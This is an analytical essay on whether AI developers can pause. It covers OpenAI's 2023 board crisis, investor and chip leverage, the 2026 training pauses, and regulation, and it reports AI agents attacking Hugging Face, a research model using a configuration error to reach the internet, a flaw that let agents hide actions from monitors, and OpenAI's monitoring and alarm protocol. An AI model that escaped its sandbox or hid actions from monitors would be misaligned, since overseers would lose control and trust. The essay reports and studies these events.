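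Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The board had appointed Emmett Shear, who had publicly argued for slower AI development, as interim chief executive, a post he held for about three days. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

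The directors had the legal right to do what they did, but that right would have been worth little if the staff had left. The directors would have controlled an office and some contracts, while their former employees built the same kind of models for Microsoft. Unlike the delivery riders, OpenAI's employees could afford to walk out, because they had other jobs waiting. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had more to lose by accepting the dismissal than by threatening to leave.

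The decision was easy to trace to the four directors, though they understood the company less well than its executives did. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Tracking failed, because within five days the company was acting on the reasons of its staff and its largest investor instead of the board's. But the directors were trying to replace a chief executive they didn't trust, not to stop a training run, so the case is weaker evidence of whether a board could halt a particular model. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. A future board could therefore try again, but would face the same difficulty if the staff disagreed.

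### Staff, investors and chip suppliers

OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to keep a leader. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for a way to slow down. They wanted government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI that automates its own development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a given place. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures on the letter and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

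Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the letter contained no threat to resign, and signing was less risky once employers had endorsed it. The letter probably made it easier for executives to publicly call for a slowdown that September. They also had the July attack on Hugging Face to consider, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

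Investors can refuse to provide money or attach conditions to it. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, on terms that could halve the total if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank gave up little by setting the condition, and the change has lasted, but it made investing in OpenAI easier without making AI harder to build.

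Investors haven't yet had to decide whether they would bear the cost of a long delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days after trading began, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the shares rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock the same day, which may explain the rise, but shareholders showed no sign of objecting.

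Chip suppliers have the most concentrated power. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that train AI. Any of them could hold back a customer by refusing to sell, but their revenue depends on sales. When they have withheld products, it was usually because a government required it. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export its most advanced machines to China since 2019, which has cost the company sales and held back Chinese chipmakers for years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine.

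A second restriction didn't last. In April 2025 the American government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Three months later, after Nvidia lobbied against the rule, the government said it would grant licences. Even a lasting restriction on chips is a poor match for people's reasons for restricting AI, because it slows a hospital's research as much as a reckless training run.

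### The pauses of 2026

Executives have the most direct power because they can order their own staff to stop a training run. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge about two and a half years later, in February 2026, and would no longer commit to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic gave up the pledge for the same reason that the two insurers dropped their reviews.

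OpenAI paused some of its training five months later, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said the new security work had caused great cost and delay. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used just to investigate the attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million.

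OpenAI also changed what its staff do when they are unsure. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, so agents might carry on for an hour, which is a long time at the speed of a trading program. But this is still an improvement in tracking, because staff are now expected to stop the activity when in doubt. Monitoring uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it watches.

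A pause on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company down. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its work on Astra, which it released the next month, because the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors, and that the total across both groups fell by about 2%.

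OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and most use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

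OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. About seven weeks later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public.

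Anthropic paused pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the pause. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

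Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The delay was probably real, because the company had disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have brought legal penalties. The prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors, while Amodei's essay presented it as evidence of caution.

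### Rules that bind every company

Amodei doesn't think such voluntary steps are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised to do the same, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

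On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors could make it easier to trace a bad decision to the people who made it. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that had good reason to stop development would still bear the resulting losses alone.

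In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models. UA.News reports that under this law, regulators could ban the release of a model they found too dangerous. Such a ban would work like the penalty in the insurance game, because no company would lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests.

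The American government has limited power over the training of AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews of new models before release (PPC Land, 2026). A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no American statute explicitly mentions large training runs or limits on capability. A president who wanted to stop a training run would have to stretch an emergency or wartime law, and the Supreme Court recently refused to let the president use one such law to impose tariffs.

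The European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such a fine would probably change how a company sells its models, but the company could also leave Europe and keep training them elsewhere. An earlier case in Italy suggests that a fine might not stop development. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The order changed how OpenAI ran the service but didn't stop it from developing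 new models in the United States.

### Were the pauses a choice?

One can read the pauses of 2026 as proof that people can stop. In five months OpenAI twice halted training and held back a finished model, and Anthropic delayed its next one. No law required this, and neither company waited for the other to promise the same. This is hard to reconcile with Ellul's belief that the most efficient method wins automatically.

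Others will see the pauses as evidence that competition sets the pace and that companies stop only for as long as it allows, as Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition would predict. The pauses were short. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's planned delay of at least six weeks was shorter than the few months that separate the leading companies. Other companies carried on in the meantime, including Meta, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August. The executives who paused also asked for rules to bind their rivals, as either insurer would.

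The short pauses don't settle whether developers could stop for longer. OpenAI said it had stopped to secure its research environments, and if that took 11 days, it had no reason to wait longer. Amodei's behaviour doesn't show whether he could stop for years either, because he doesn't want to. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

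The appeals for joint action are ambiguous too. A company that could not stop alone because of its rivals would ask for common rules, but so would one that was willing to stop alone but feared a rival's accident. Critics have also suggested a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected people to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for its share sale.

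Knowing why a pause ended would help show whether people or competition were in control. If people are in control, a pause should end when the company has solved the problem that caused it, so harder problems should mean longer pauses. If competition is in control, the pause should end when a rival is about to catch up, whatever the safety tests show. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the company publishes its conditions for resuming beforehand and lets somebody independent check them. After OpenAI resumed in October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed flaws they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that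 the evaluators had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the progress on security by January. If Anthropic extends it after a competitor has released a stronger model, that will be good evidence that people can stop even when stopping puts them at a disadvantage. If it starts training on schedule with the security work unfinished, competition will be the more likely explanation. If it starts on schedule with the work finished, the outcome will be consistent with both human control and competitive pressure.

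Repeated pauses would be better evidence than a single pause that executives can stop development whenever safety requires it. Suppose a company is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival never stops. One six-week pause leaves the company seven weeks ahead and a second leaves it one week ahead, but a third puts it five weeks behind. Executives who can stop whenever safety requires it should be as ready to take the third pause as the first. Nobody has yet shown that readiness, and so far executives have stopped only particular kinds of training for weeks at a time, without clearly losing their place in the race.

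### Agreeing on what to limit

Before OpenAI paused in 2026, *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed a way companies could pause together. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, and other developers stop related work when they learn of it. All of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The other developers did learn of OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic suspended some of its own tests that gave models internet access, but no agreement obliged any company to stop.

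On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared ceiling on capability that no developer would pass until companies could monitor their models better. This requires a common measure, and one he suggested is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a piece of text) in material it hasn't seen. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%, while a model at 0.69 would give it about 50%.

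A ceiling on perplexity alone would miss much of the progress in AI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Companies also test their models on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki accepts these problems and wants to combine several measures. Until companies agree on which measures to use, a promise to stay below a ceiling will be hard to check, much as the silent players in Ostrom's laboratory couldn't check on one another.

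### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems have no formal power over their own development, but they have influenced it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused OpenAI to stop training for two weeks, though nothing suggests that they intended the pause. AI systems may have more influence through their ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

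OpenAI's figures show that its staff quickly took up AI agents. Before June, the agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than the people did. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

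OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures for hours of work suggest, because people will spend more of their time on whatever agents can't do. OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown, which by itself would allow more experiments. Over the previous six months, a person had still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI program judged which tasks had succeeded.

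The two companies' leaders explain the recent acceleration differently. Amodei attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and more computing power, and less to automation, even though OpenAI has published more detailed figures on automated research than any other developer. Both could be right about their own companies.

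OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. Its data partly support this, since agents did very little of the high-level planning. But people base their plans on what they know, and some of that now comes from agents, which monitor training runs and analyse experiments. For example, an agent might run 50 experiments and report the three it finds most promising. The researcher then chooses among the three and believes she is directing the work, although the agent has already ruled out the other 47. She loses nothing if she would have chosen the same three, but she can find that out only by looking at some of the others.

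As agents do more, researchers will have less time to check each hour of their work. With 3.1 hours of agents' work for every hour of a researcher's, someone who did nothing but check it would have about 19 minutes per hour of work. At 30 to one, she would have two minutes. Agents could then follow every instruction, and so track the researchers' proximal reasons perfectly, while nobody could tell whether the research program as a whole still served the company's more distant aim of keeping safety ahead of capability. The program would also fail the tracing condition. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that systems whose actions no person understands and endorses are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

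Managers also lose some control as their company comes to depend on agents, because they can still order the agents off but would lose much more by doing so. Suppose a day of an agent's work is worth a third of a day of a person's. At 3.1 agent-days per human day, switching off the agents would cut the company's output roughly in half. In January, when the typical researcher used them only modestly, it would have made little difference. People's habits change too. OpenAI reports that one team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because attendance had fallen as researchers turned to agents.

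To slow this process, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If each new model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. A longer wait would therefore matter most if AI research became almost fully automatic, which Amodei says has not happened yet.

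The 14-day rule exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what belongs in that category. Many techniques make a model both safer and more useful, such as those that help it follow instructions more reliably. Embedded evaluators could check how the company classifies its research, if they see enough of it. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.
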